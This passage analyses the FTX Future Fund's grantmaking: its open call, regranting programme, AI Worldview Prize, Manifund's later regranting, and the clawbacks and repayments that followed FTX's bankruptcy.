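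The results could reflect either bias or fair judgement. People who have worked on AI safety for years should, on average, write better proposals about it than newcomers, so a fair review could also favour the movement's members. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing insiders and outsiders whose proposals were equally good, but the fund released neither the rejected applications nor any scores broken down by applicants' background.

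In a comment on the June update, Parker Whitfill suggested that the fund could learn more about its decisions by following up, after a few years, on projects that had scored just above and just below the level needed for funding. Projects that close to the line should be very similar, so a later difference in their success would mostly reflect the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would have shown how much the money mattered for borderline projects, but detecting a bias towards insiders would have required a separate comparison. The fund closed four months after Whitfill's suggestion, long before such a study could have begun.

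### Silence, paperwork and feedback

Some applicants could not tell whether the fund had received their form. About a dozen people commented on the launch announcement to report missing confirmation emails, some of which turned up in spam folders. One applicant got an error that the answers were too long and could not submit the form. Another got round the same error by attaching a document and leaving most of the form blank. Some institutions' security settings blocked the form because it allowed file uploads. Beckstead advised one affected applicant to use a different Google account or send links.

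The simple form saved applicants time, but it also caused difficulty for universities because it left out details about the funder that large institutions require before they can accept a grant. An administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked on 31 March for the foundation's full name, address and proof of charitable status, then posted much the same request on 10 May. In June, a colleague at the Irvine campus wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status in the United States. Without proof, it would have to charge its full overhead rate, which the fund did not allow.

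Most people received a decision on time, but some of the delays were serious for those involved. One applicant expected news by 20 April, wrote to the fund in early May and heard nothing until they posted a comment on 10 May. The matter was then resolved within a day. Another applicant was still waiting for a decision in July.

The longest argument was about rejected applicants, who received no reasons. Under Beckstead's post, a commenter called Tee said this could do particular damage to established organisations, whose supporters wanted to know what a rejection implied about the quality of the organisations' work. Beckstead replied that giving good feedback to everyone who wanted it would take too much time from the fund's other programmes. He also worried about lawsuit threats and about angry applicants quoting badly worded replies on Twitter. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give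 constructive feedback on thousands of applications.

Ferenc Huszár, who thought any feedback was better than none, argued that if the team could evaluate all those proposals well enough to allocate many millions of dollars, it should be able to tell people something about the result. Robert Wiblin, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defended the fund. He said that time spent on explanations would leave less for assessing proposals, and that he would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it.

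Much of this disagreement disappears if the feedback is very simple. A commenter called Khorton proposed a few standard replies, such as that a project was outside the fund's scope, or that it was relevant but the team had doubts about the founders or the plan. Wiblin agreed that choosing the main reason from a list was probably fine. John Maxwell described how the recruitment company TripleByte gave every candidate feedback by choosing from prewritten paragraphs, which took about 30 seconds per person. At that speed, replies to all the Future Fund's unsuccessful applicants would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Beckstead found the TripleByte model interesting and said the team would reconsider the question before another call.

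Peter Elam, whom the fund turned down, still praised the call for its lack of red tape, tolerance of failure and quick decisions. He thought its greatest effect might be to persuade other large funders to simplify their own applications. He worried that the process might exhaust its reviewers, which would make the fund unlikely to repeat it.

### What the team would have changed

Beckstead and colleagues listed four changes they would consider if they ran the call again.

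- They would spend less time on borderline applications. Looking closely only at those with a first score of 6 or more would have cut the number by more than half, but the fund would have lost about eight of its 69 grants. Whether that was a good trade depends on how valuable those eight were.
- They would ask applicants to be more concrete about their plans and about how the project would raise humanity's chances over thousands of years. The original form already requested very concrete plans for the coming months, so another instruction might not have made much difference. The team's preference for first drafts and prototypes suggests a more practical request, which is to ask for an example of the work.
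- They would ask for more information about existing funding and applications to other funders. This would have helped the team judge whether a project needed its money, a question that the published grant records leave largely open.
- They would rely more on regrantors and paid outside reviewers. This would have freed the team for other work, though somebody would still have had to read the applications.

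This list left out the time that applicants spent. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the update, pointed out that an open call probably takes up much more of applicants' time than regranting does. If each unsuccessful application took only five hours, the total was about 8,000 hours. A short first stage, with a full application only from people who passed it, could have saved time for both applicants and reviewers.

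The four changes would have made the call easier to run, but none would have given outsiders more time to prepare. The fund closed in November without holding another call.

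## Regranting, staff-led grants and the tests left unfinished

By the end of June 2022, the method that most excited the Future Fund's team was regranting, in which outsiders with budgets recommended grants.

### How regranting worked

The programme started on the same day as the open call. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first cohort of 21 people (leopold is Aschenbrenner's forum name). Anyone could ask to join by recommending at least one grant and filling in a short form. In early April the team expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and added more than 50 grant recommenders who had no budgets.

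The team wanted people with good judgement who would actively help projects start. It warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would receive no budget. Budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the lower end, and they expired after about six months.

Regrantors worked part-time and independently. They were responsible for finding ideas, dealing with recipients and the quality of the work. The fund intended to approve their recommendations unless screening found a problem. Staff checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest, bad effects on the effective altruism community and anything that did not fit the foundation's charitable purposes. They were also less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruism funders already supported. Regrantors could recommend friends or colleagues but had to disclose any conflict of interest,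 and the fund could refuse a grant because of it.

The fund usually decided within 72 hours and then arranged the payment. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach also had a job offer from a law firm, which was about to expire. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he chose the biosecurity work.

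The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started. Paying for volume encourages regrantors to give money away, and paying for quality was a check on that. But tying pay to the fund's later support also gives regrantors a reason to pick projects the staff will like, when the programme was meant to find things the staff would overlook.

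### Results to mid-June 2022

By mid-June, about ten weeks into the full programme's six months, regrantors had spent $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside, a little behind an even pace. More than half of them had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. If there were about 100 regrantors, fewer than 50 of them made all 168 grants, so the early results mostly reflect the judgement of that smaller group.

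More than 30 of the grants, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000, paid for training or a change of career. Larger grants included $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting and $500,000 for the Public Editor Project, which used human feedback and machine learning to label reasoning errors in news articles. A regrant of $150,000 paid for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

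Beckstead and colleagues judged the programme on seven points and rated none of them worse than expected. It had done better than they expected at finding new things to fund, and at avoiding waste, harmful grants and quarrels over who got a budget. It took about as much staff time as they had planned. They saw promising signs that it was starting new projects and bringing in new people, but thought it was too early to tell. The founders' past work looked impressive, but they had done little in their new fields.

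### What the 80% figure measures

As evidence that regrantors were not wasting money, the team said that about 80% of the money had gone to grants the staff would probably have been happy to make without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. This figure measures whether the staff agreed with grants once they had seen them, so it does not show that the fund would have made those grants without regrantors. The team also wrote that most regrants seemed to be opportunities it would not otherwise have known about.

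If both statements are right, regranting mainly helped the fund find projects. For four fifths of the money, regrantors found the projects, but the staff would have made the same funding decisions. The fund relied on regrantors' judgement only for the other fifth, about $6 million.

The 80% is a share of dollars, however, while the claim about new opportunities seems to be about the number of grants. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million. If the staff had liked all 11, they would have needed to like only about $2 million of the rest to reach 80%. The large grants could have gone mostly to groups the team already knew, and the unfamiliar recipients could all have received grants below $50,000. There were 110 of those, totaling only $2 million. The update doesn't report how much of the money went to new opportunities, so it is unclear whether regranting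 found new uses for large sums or mainly for small ones.

Staff agreement is also an awkward measure of a grant's quality. The team liked regranting partly because it compensated for the team's own blind spots, and staff would be inclined to turn down a good grant that fell in one of them. The 80% agreement rate offers some reassurance that money wasn't wasted, but a programme that found more of what the team was missing might have scored lower.

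### Staff-led grants as a baseline

The staff-led grants went as the team had expected. Beckstead had made grants in much the same way at Open Philanthropy, so the team expected few surprises. It thought there would be some easy choices and a good return on its time, but that the best grants "would largely get funded anyway" and that this kind of grantmaking could not grow very large.

The staff-led grants included $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship's scholarships and summer programme, and $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and an office for effective altruist organisations. The new methods had to do better than staff-led grants at finding projects that other funders would miss. The team thought most regrants were new to it and about as good as its other grants, which suggests that regranting did so. The team gave no figure for staff hours per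 dollar on staff-led grants, so they are a less useful baseline for efficiency.

### Twice the value per hour

The team felt that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for its time as the open call. It also reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar. If a dollar of regrants did about as much good as a dollar from the open call, that difference in staff time would be enough to produce the team's estimate. The team did not say whether it had reasoned this way.

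The comparison of staff time is more reliable than the comparison of value, because the team could estimate its own hours. It even included the one-off work of designing the regranting programme. The people who designed and ran both methods judged the value of each themselves, within months of the first grants and before the new projects had results.

Dominik Peters, a reader, asked whether the figure counted regrantors' time. The only reply came from Cotton-Barratt, who thought applicants' time would make a fair comparison difficult either way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the open call took 1,000 staff hours, or 37 for each million dollars. At half that rate, regranting would have taken about 570 staff hours. If 50 active regrantors then spent ten hours each, the total would be about 1,070 hours, or 35 for each million, and regranting would lose nearly all of its advantage.

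Leaving those hours out makes sense if the fund's own staff were the bottleneck, as they seem to have been. The programme used many people's spare time to reduce the workload of a few staff. But many regrantors had other work, some of it probably on the problems the fund cared about, and they could have spent those hours on it instead. The fund did not publish what it paid them.

### How the fund could have tested its grants

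Parker Whitfill made three suggestions under the June update, one of which was to follow up projects just above and just below the funding line. Suppose that reviewers score projects out of 100 and fund everything that gets 60 or more. Twenty projects score 60 or 61, and another 20 score 58 or 59. Three years later, 12 of the 20 funded projects have produced something useful, compared with five of the 20 unfunded ones. The money probably explains most of that difference. Comparing all funded projects with all rejected ones would show a much bigger gap, but much of it would be there because the funded projects were better to begin with.

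The Future Fund had no line that clear. It turned down most of the open-call applications that its first reviewers had rated highly. To use the method, the team would have had to give every application a final score and then mostly follow those scores.

Whitfill also noticed that the team had chosen participants in the regranting programme partly at random. Economists make similar use of courts that assign cases to judges at random. If a strict judge's defendants later do worse than a lenient judge's, the harsher sentences are a likely cause, because the two groups of defendants should otherwise be similar. Whitfill thought the fund could use this method to learn whether, for example, regrantors who preferred large grants got better results.

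The comparison with courts is imperfect because regrantors found their own recipients, while judges do not pick their defendants. A generous regrantor might do well because large grants work or because they know unusually able people. The lottery would allow a cleaner comparison between people who got a budget and people who got only the recommendation form. If a lottery gave budgets to 20 of 40 equally suitable people, and two years later those 20 had started 14 good projects while the other 20 had started eight, the budgets would be the likely reason for the extra six. The fund could then ask whether six projects were worth the additional money. But it never said how many places it had filled by lottery, and any difference would have been hard to detect with small numbers.

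The third idea was to approve some grants at random. This would have given the clearest answer, but it would have meant refusing some projects that the staff believed in. All three methods required someone to go back after a few years and assess both the rejected and the funded applications.

### Should the names have been public?

The fund kept its list of regrantors private. When Brian Tan asked in March whether it would announce the first cohort, Aschenbrenner replied that it had no plans to "for now". In July, a forum user called quinn asked why applicants could not look up, for example, the email address of every regrantor interested in epistemic institutions.

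Jeff Kaufman guessed that people seeking money would overwhelm anyone on a public list. He also thought publishing a list would change the programme, which was meant to let people act on the local knowledge they already had rather than turn them into ordinary grantmakers. Ryan Carey objected on safety grounds. Applicants could tailor a proposal to the regrantor most likely to accept it, and with enough regrantors, someone with a harmful project might need to persuade only one. The fund's screening would then have been the only remaining protection.

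Gavin, another commenter, worried that publicity might make regrantors wonder whether every new acquaintance was after money, in a movement where colleagues are often friends. A former grantmaker had told him they had moved on partly because of the flattery. Gavin thought the risks of secrecy, including nepotism and too little accountability, were smaller, and said the open call had previously balanced them by giving strangers a way to apply.

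By July that route had closed, and the fund's public forms were gone too. Someone who did not know a regrantor, or did not know that they knew one, had no obvious way to approach the fund. Secrecy is easier to defend when a programme runs alongside an open application process than when it has largely replaced one.

It also left the fund as the only judge of conflicts of interest. Regrantors had to tell the staff about personal connections, but the public grant list did not show who had recommended whom. One compromise, which Gavin liked, was for regrantors to publish anonymously what they were looking for, with a form attached. This would have let strangers apply without exposing regrantors to lobbying. It would have done less for accountability, because nobody outside the fund could have linked a regrantor to the good or bad grants they had recommended.

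### Plans that the bankruptcy cut short

The regranting trial was due to end around the start of October, after which the team planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. In June it guessed that regranting should probably continue in some form. On 18 October a forum user, Carson Jones, asked under the launch post whether the programme had finished, and got no answer. The team resigned on 11 November without publishing a review.

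The team had also been working on a standard way to estimate the expected cost-effectiveness of its grants and investments, which would have let it compare regranting, the open call and staff-led grants on one scale. Founder recruitment, another priority for the second half of the year, was aimed directly at the open call's main failure and may have been the method the fund needed most. It had barely begun in June, so the fund closed with very little evidence about it.

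### The AI Worldview Prize

The test of prizes got further. On 23 September the Future Fund invited people to try to change its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap systems able to do any human job. It published three probabilities, which were Beckstead's, and offered prize money for analysis that changed them enough.

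| Question | Starting estimate | Estimate needed for $500,000 | Estimate needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 1 January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 1 January 2100? | 60% | 30% | None offered |

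The fund also offered prizes of $200,000 for work that became the standard reference on one of these questions, or the standard criticism of the fund's position. It promised to award at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000 even if nobody changed the probabilities. The fund said the top prizes were so large because better answers could save it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. Some people also argued that experts could easily refute speculation about AI but had not bothered to, and large prizes would test that claim.

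Because the fund would judge whether entries had changed its own mind, it could have avoided paying prizes by refusing to be persuaded. To guard against this, it asked the forecasting company Good Judgment to select a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer-term events. The panel would separately read a selection of entries, and the fund would pay additional prizes to entrants the panel thought it had wrongly passed over. If the panel had changed its estimates and the fund had not, the fund's judges would probably have been at fault, whereas if neither had changed, the more likely cause would have been the arguments.

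The contest was due to stay open for three months, but FTX filed for bankruptcy after seven weeks. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Ten days after the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy promised a new competition, partly so that people's work on the old one would not go to waste (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of those people, porby, commented that their essay was "extremely unlikely" to have existed without a prize or some other payment. The work had taken a week away from business unrelated to AI, but no time from porby's part-time AI safety research. This is one person's account, but it is direct evidence that a prize can produce extra work. Porby had also noticed that another contest created a temptation to hold back information so that an entry would look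 more original.

The new contest opened in March 2023 with six prizes totalling $225,000. The rules in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, by Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), no longer required an entry to move a probability past a threshold. An essay could win by clarifying a concept or showing what further research would be useful. All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. David Thorstad, a commenter, wanted outside experts on the panel because a group with strong and unusual views about AI might reward essays that shared them. Another commenter, Larks, answered that the contest was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's decisions, and only its staff could say which arguments had done that. Thorstad replied that an argument can persuade a funder without being right. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have addressed part of his objection, but the new contest had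 nothing similar.

The contest drew 135 entries. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years and to one disputing an analogy between human evolution and AI training. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft did not report whether any judge's probabilities had changed. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants had tried to persuade one another about existential risks. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. The tournament was a planned research project that ran from June to October 2022, mostly before the Future Fund offered any prize.

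The Future Fund wanted to learn whether very large rewards would draw serious experts into a debate they had ignored. The successor saved much of the entrants' work, but it could not complete that test because nobody offered rewards of that size again.

### Manifund's version of regranting

Regranting's influence lasted longer. In 2023 Manifund, a charitable offshoot of the prediction-market company Manifold, launched a programme openly modelled on the Future Fund's. It began with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and about $2 million in total. Manifund put the Future Fund's regranting at roughly $100 million over six months, but that is close to the amount set aside for regranting. Regrantors had committed at most about $59 million by September, a figure that treats all of the roughly $28 million added to the fund's whole portfolio since June as regrants.

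Manifund's main change was to make regranting public. It publishes the regrantor, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for each grant. People looking for money can post a project on the site for any regrantor to see, and outside donors can add to the budget of a regrantor they trust. Its regrantors were also volunteers. Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, suspected that the Future Fund's system for paying regrantors had created bad incentives and looked bad.

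Publicity soon brought some of the scrutiny its supporters had hoped for. An anonymous commenter objected that Chen's wife, who worked at Manifund, had a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that the two of them held budgets mainly to test their own website, and invited readers to judge the grants she had already recommended. Under the Future Fund's rules, no outsider could have raised the question. Manifund also did not get, at first, the flood of applicants that Kaufman had feared. Its regrantors were spending more slowly than it had expected, and Chen hoped the public launch would bring them more proposals. A programme with $2 million attracts less lobbying than one with $100 million, so Manifund's experience is only modest evidence that the Future Fund could have published its list.

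Manifund has run the programme every year since. In its 2025 round, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the round, an average of about $14,000 each, compared with about $185,000 for Future Fund regrants. Manifund came to prefer small grants. In its 2025 guidance, it told regrantors that good grants are often "local, small & fast", and that an organisation which had already raised $1 million should be visible to larger funders without regrantors' help.

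Regrantors did not always follow this advice. The largest recipient in the 2025 round was Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors, about 18% of the round's money. Another $135,000 went to Lightcone, which the Future Fund's staff had supported in 2022. One of Lightcone's four backers, Marius Hobbhahn, noted that he had not meant to use his budget for this kind of grant. Experts who can choose freely often support organisations they already know and admire, so a regranting programme can duplicate what other funders do.

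Manifund has been fairly candid about this problem. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson, a new staff member, reviewed three regrants he liked and three he thought were a poor fit. Each poor fit was a grant of $100,000 or more from a single regrantor to an organisation that already had other support. One was $200,000 from Aschenbrenner, by then a Manifund regrantor, for a confidential project at the research group Epoch AI. Another was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Richardson thought the publication was promising but said a donor who wanted to support it could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion, saying the publication was only a few weeks old.

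### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. In August 2023 four regrantors gave its founders $143,000, their first research funding. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored co-founder Jesse Hoogland and knew him better than a distant funder would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist grantmaker, gave Timaeus $455,000 later that year. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

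Manifund (2026) asked what the early grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and the donors had owned shares in it.

1. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, which comes to $32 million.
2. Timaeus had raised $599,700 in 2023, so its funding had grown about 53 times.
3. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

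The calculation treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that the group would have sold the same share of itself each time. The result also depends heavily on the 20%. Manifund called that figure conservative, because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the rest from the UK's AI Security Institute. The stake would be worth about $19 million at 50% and $3.8 million at 10%, which would not cover the programme. The break-even point is a little under 14%.

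A start-up investor can sell shares for money, but the $7.6 million exists only on paper. It measures how much another funder was willing to spend on the group's future work. Coefficient Giving may have judged well, but its grant shows only that it expected good results. Research that needs a lot of staff and computing power will also attract larger grants than cheaper research of equal value.

The early grant may have made much less difference than the calculation implies. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that Manifund's contribution was to let it start several months sooner and with more security. Hoogland agreed that it had started months sooner and was "pretty sure" that the grant had also helped with later fundraising. If Timaeus would otherwise have started just a few months later, the early donors should get credit for those months,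 which are worth far less than a fixed share of everything that followed.

Publicity makes later fundraising an even less independent measure. Manifund wrote that its regrantors' published reasons for supporting Timaeus had been useful evidence when the group applied to larger funders. This helped a group that deserved support. But a public endorsement from well-known researchers could also help a weaker group raise money, and the same calculation would then count that money as proof that the endorsement was right.

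Manifund also picked Timaeus in hindsight, from 331 regrants. It argues that a few successes can justify a programme, as they do in venture capital, and this is reasonable if the successes are real. Several of its other early grants went to people who later did well. A $7,200 grant paid for the philosopher Robert Long to research AI consciousness for five weeks that he might otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's Claude models.

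These cases are good evidence that a well-placed individual can spot people before the large funders do, which was the Future Fund's central hope for regranting. They provide less evidence about whether the method can handle $100 million in six months. In its appeal for 2026, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because anyone's knowledge of good opportunities runs out. By that reasoning, a larger programme needs many more regrantors, each with a modest budget. Manifund hoped to have 35 regrantors if it could raise $5 million, a twentieth of what the Future Fund had set aside.

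## What was paid, what was lost and what was returned

FTX collapsed in little more than a week. In early November 2022, CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them all because Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had let Alameda use customers' deposits. The fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded the grants. FTX and its related companies, more than 130 in all, filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. A federal appeals court upheld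 his conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

### How much reached grantees

The Future Fund published its commitments but not its payments, so any figure for what reached grantees is an estimate. The best starting point is a November 2022 Bloomberg News report, which cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that grantees would never receive about $90 million of what the fund had promised them. The fund had committed more than $160 million by September, which suggests that it paid roughly $70 million, or 44%.

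If that is right, the fund paid out less than the $100 million it had planned to distribute in 2022, although it had promised much more. Multi-year grants probably explain part of the difference, since a funder can pay them in instalments. Recipients lost any instalments that were still unpaid when FTX failed.

The $70 million is a rough figure because the two numbers behind it may not cover the same grants.

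| Assumption | Committed | Never paid | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both published figures cover the same grants | $160M | $90M | $70M |
| The $160M includes two refused offers that the $90M leaves out | $152M | $90M | $62M |
| The fund committed another $15M in the autumn (an invented amount) | $175M | $90M | $85M |

Our World in Data turned down an offer of $7.5 million, and MITRE, an American research organisation that the fund had asked to study bioweapon security, turned down $485,000. MITRE told Bloomberg News that it had asked the fund to take the grant off its website. The public list therefore included at least one refused grant, and the fund's totals may have too.

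Late commitments would instead raise the estimate. The list of roughly 200 recipients that reporters used in November was due for its quarterly update, so Bloomberg's source may have counted newer grants among the unpaid $90 million. If so, the $90 million should be subtracted from a total higher than $160 million, and more money reached grantees than estimated.

The $160 million probably included investments in companies, while Bloomberg described the $90 million as grants. If the fund also left some investments unpaid, the $70 million figure is too high.

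Other estimates put the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million. If the fund had paid that much and left another $90 million unpaid, it would have committed $190 million. To reach that total, it would have had to make about $30 million in new commitments between September and early November, roughly as much as it had added over the whole summer. That is possible, but the $100 million may be a rough count of the grants on the public lists. Payments of between $60 million and $85 million fit the published figures better.

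Some of the money that grantees received was also hard to use. 1Day Sooner, a non-profit working on pandemic preparedness and vaccine equity, received a $350,000 grant in August 2022. In November its spokesperson, Jake Eberts, told Bloomberg that it had not spent any of the money and had no immediate plans to. Hiring staff with a grant is risky if the organisation might have to repay it, so the collapse could stop a project even after the grantee had been paid.

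### Which payments an estate can recover

A bankrupt company has to divide what it has left among its creditors. If it gave money away or paid favoured creditors shortly before it failed, less remains for everyone else. Bankruptcy law therefore allows the estate to reverse certain payments, even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. Lawyers often call this a clawback.

Soon after the collapse, a lawyer at Open Philanthropy explained the main kinds of claim to worried grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware later set out the detailed tests in its *Memorandum Order* in a case against Neil Patel, a marketer whose companies had received over $30 million from FTX. This table follows that order.

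| Claim | What the estate must show | Usual period before bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | An insolvent company paid an existing debt, and the creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation | 90 days, or one year for insiders |
| Actual fraudulent transfer | The company moved its property to hinder, delay or defraud creditors | Two years |
| Constructive fraudulent transfer | The company was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return | Two years |

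Suppose a company owes ten suppliers $100 each and has only $500. If it pays one supplier in full the day before filing for bankruptcy, the other nine share $400 and receive about $44 each. If the estate recovers that payment as a preference, all ten suppliers receive $50.

A fraudulent transfer claim, by contrast, doesn't depend on the company having owed the recipient anything. The estate can argue that the company's leaders intended to cheat creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received too little in return for what it gave away. Charities are particularly exposed to the second argument because a donor may get gratitude or good publicity from a gift, but seldom gets anything worth the same amount of money.

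For FTX, the 90-day period began on 13 August 2022. The two-year period began in November 2020, more than a year before the Future Fund opened, so it covered every grant the fund paid. According to the guide for grantees, estates bring fraudulent transfer claims less often and find them harder to prove, and such claims were likely to focus on larger or irregular payments.

1Day Sooner received $25,000 in May 2022. Eberts told Bloomberg that the money came by wire from North Dimension, one of the bankrupt FTX companies, and that 1Day Sooner had already spent it. Under these rules, the payment was too early for an ordinary preference claim. The estate could have used the one-year period only if 1Day Sooner had been an insider, meaning a party whose close relationship with the company had affected their dealings.

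The payment fell within the two-year period for a fraudulent transfer claim. North Dimension was itself bankrupt, which would have made it easier to show that the money belonged to the estate. Because the payment was a gift, a constructive fraud claim would have depended mainly on whether North Dimension was insolvent in May. To prove actual fraud, the estate would have needed to show that FTX's leaders made the gift to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The estate could still have brought a claim if the recipient had spent the money, but legal costs might have made $25,000 hardly worth pursuing.

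### Defences and the foundation in the middle

A grantee facing a demand could repay, negotiate a settlement or fight the claim in court. In its defence, it could argue that FTX was still solvent when it made the payment, as a reader did in the forum thread *Process for returning FTX funds announced*. It could also argue that the foundation had received money in order to make grants and had met that obligation by making them. A reader replied that the grants gave the insolvent companies nothing of value in return.

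Good faith helps a recipient most if they also gave something of value in return. A shop that sold FTX a desk at a normal price did so, but a charity that accepted a gift gave nothing comparable. Charities were also poorly placed to detect the fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, told Bloomberg that large investors with far greater resources had examined FTX and missed it.

Patel's case offered a better defence against some preference claims. FTX had paid one of his companies $14.8 million before the company did any work. Judge Karen Owens dismissed the preference claim over that money because someone who pays in advance is not settling an existing debt. Grants also tend to pay for future work, so a recipient who was paid after 13 August might make a similar argument. But Owens let the fraudulent transfer claims against Patel continue, and a grantee who defeated a preference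 claim could still face a fraudulent transfer claim.

Many grants had come through FTX Foundation Inc, later renamed FTX Philanthropy, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. An estate can generally recover only its own companies' property, so grantees might be able to keep this money if it had belonged to the foundation.

Goodly Labs, a non-profit, used this defence when the estate demanded the $685,000 it had received, $500,000 of it in March 2022 and $185,000 that October. Owens, of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, rejected the argument in a February 2026 ruling, *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The estate alleged that the same people controlled FTX and the foundation, that the foundation's money came mostly from Alameda funds mixed with customers' deposits, and that each payment passed through the foundation to Goodly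 on the same day. Owens ruled that these allegations, if true, could make the whole sequence a single transfer of the bankrupt companies' property.

Goodly also argued that the estate had not connected the donations to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that charitable giving could have improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, which helped hide the fraud and attract the new money FTX needed to cover the shortfall in its accounts. The same reasoning could apply to many of the foundation's other gifts, though Owens did not identify Goodly's money in the order as coming from the Future Fund.

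Owens did dismiss a claim for unjust enrichment, because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The five fraudulent transfer claims remained. At that stage of a case, a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the estate still had to prove them.

### What recipients gave back

The largest known repayment by a charity came from Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. It announced in late 2023 that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

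The Centre for Effective Altruism was due about $14 million from the Future Fund. Effective Ventures repaid an amount equal to whatever part of that grant reached the centre through it in 2022. The centre may still have used some of the original money, because the settlement could be paid from other funds. Effective Ventures said it had paid with money from FTX itself or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it, so people who gave to its projects later could be confident that their donations were not going to FTX's creditors.

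If all of the $26.8 million repaid had originally come from the Future Fund, the fund's estimated net payments would fall from $70 million to about $43 million. But some of it may have come from other parts of the foundation or directly from FTX, so the reduction could be smaller.

Many other organisations settled. In 2024 an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. Open Philanthropy drew grantees' attention to the finding. The total probably includes the Effective Ventures settlement, which would make up 38% of it.

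The examiner's $70 million includes money from a much wider group of donations than the Future Fund's, so its match with the estimate of what the fund paid is a coincidence and does not mean that grantees returned everything. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable gifts by the FTX group, while the Future Fund's June accounts showed 262 grants and investments. Some of the group's gifts were unrelated to the fund's programme.

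Two planned repayments involved donations outside the fund's records. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, said it would return the first $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant. That money came from Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023). Stanford University also agreed to return donations, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The estate had accused Bankman-Fried's father, a Stanford professor, of repeatedly trying to direct FTX money to the university.

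The examiner found that the estate had started with the largest donations and worked down. For the smallest, its lawyers had concluded that further action would probably cost more than it recovered. The examiner did not define "smallest", and the lawyer who discussed the finding for Open Philanthropy knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had already received demands. The Future Fund's commitments of less than $50,000 each totaled only $2 million in June 2022, so the estate had little to gain from pursuing them all.

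### Lawsuits before and after the deadline

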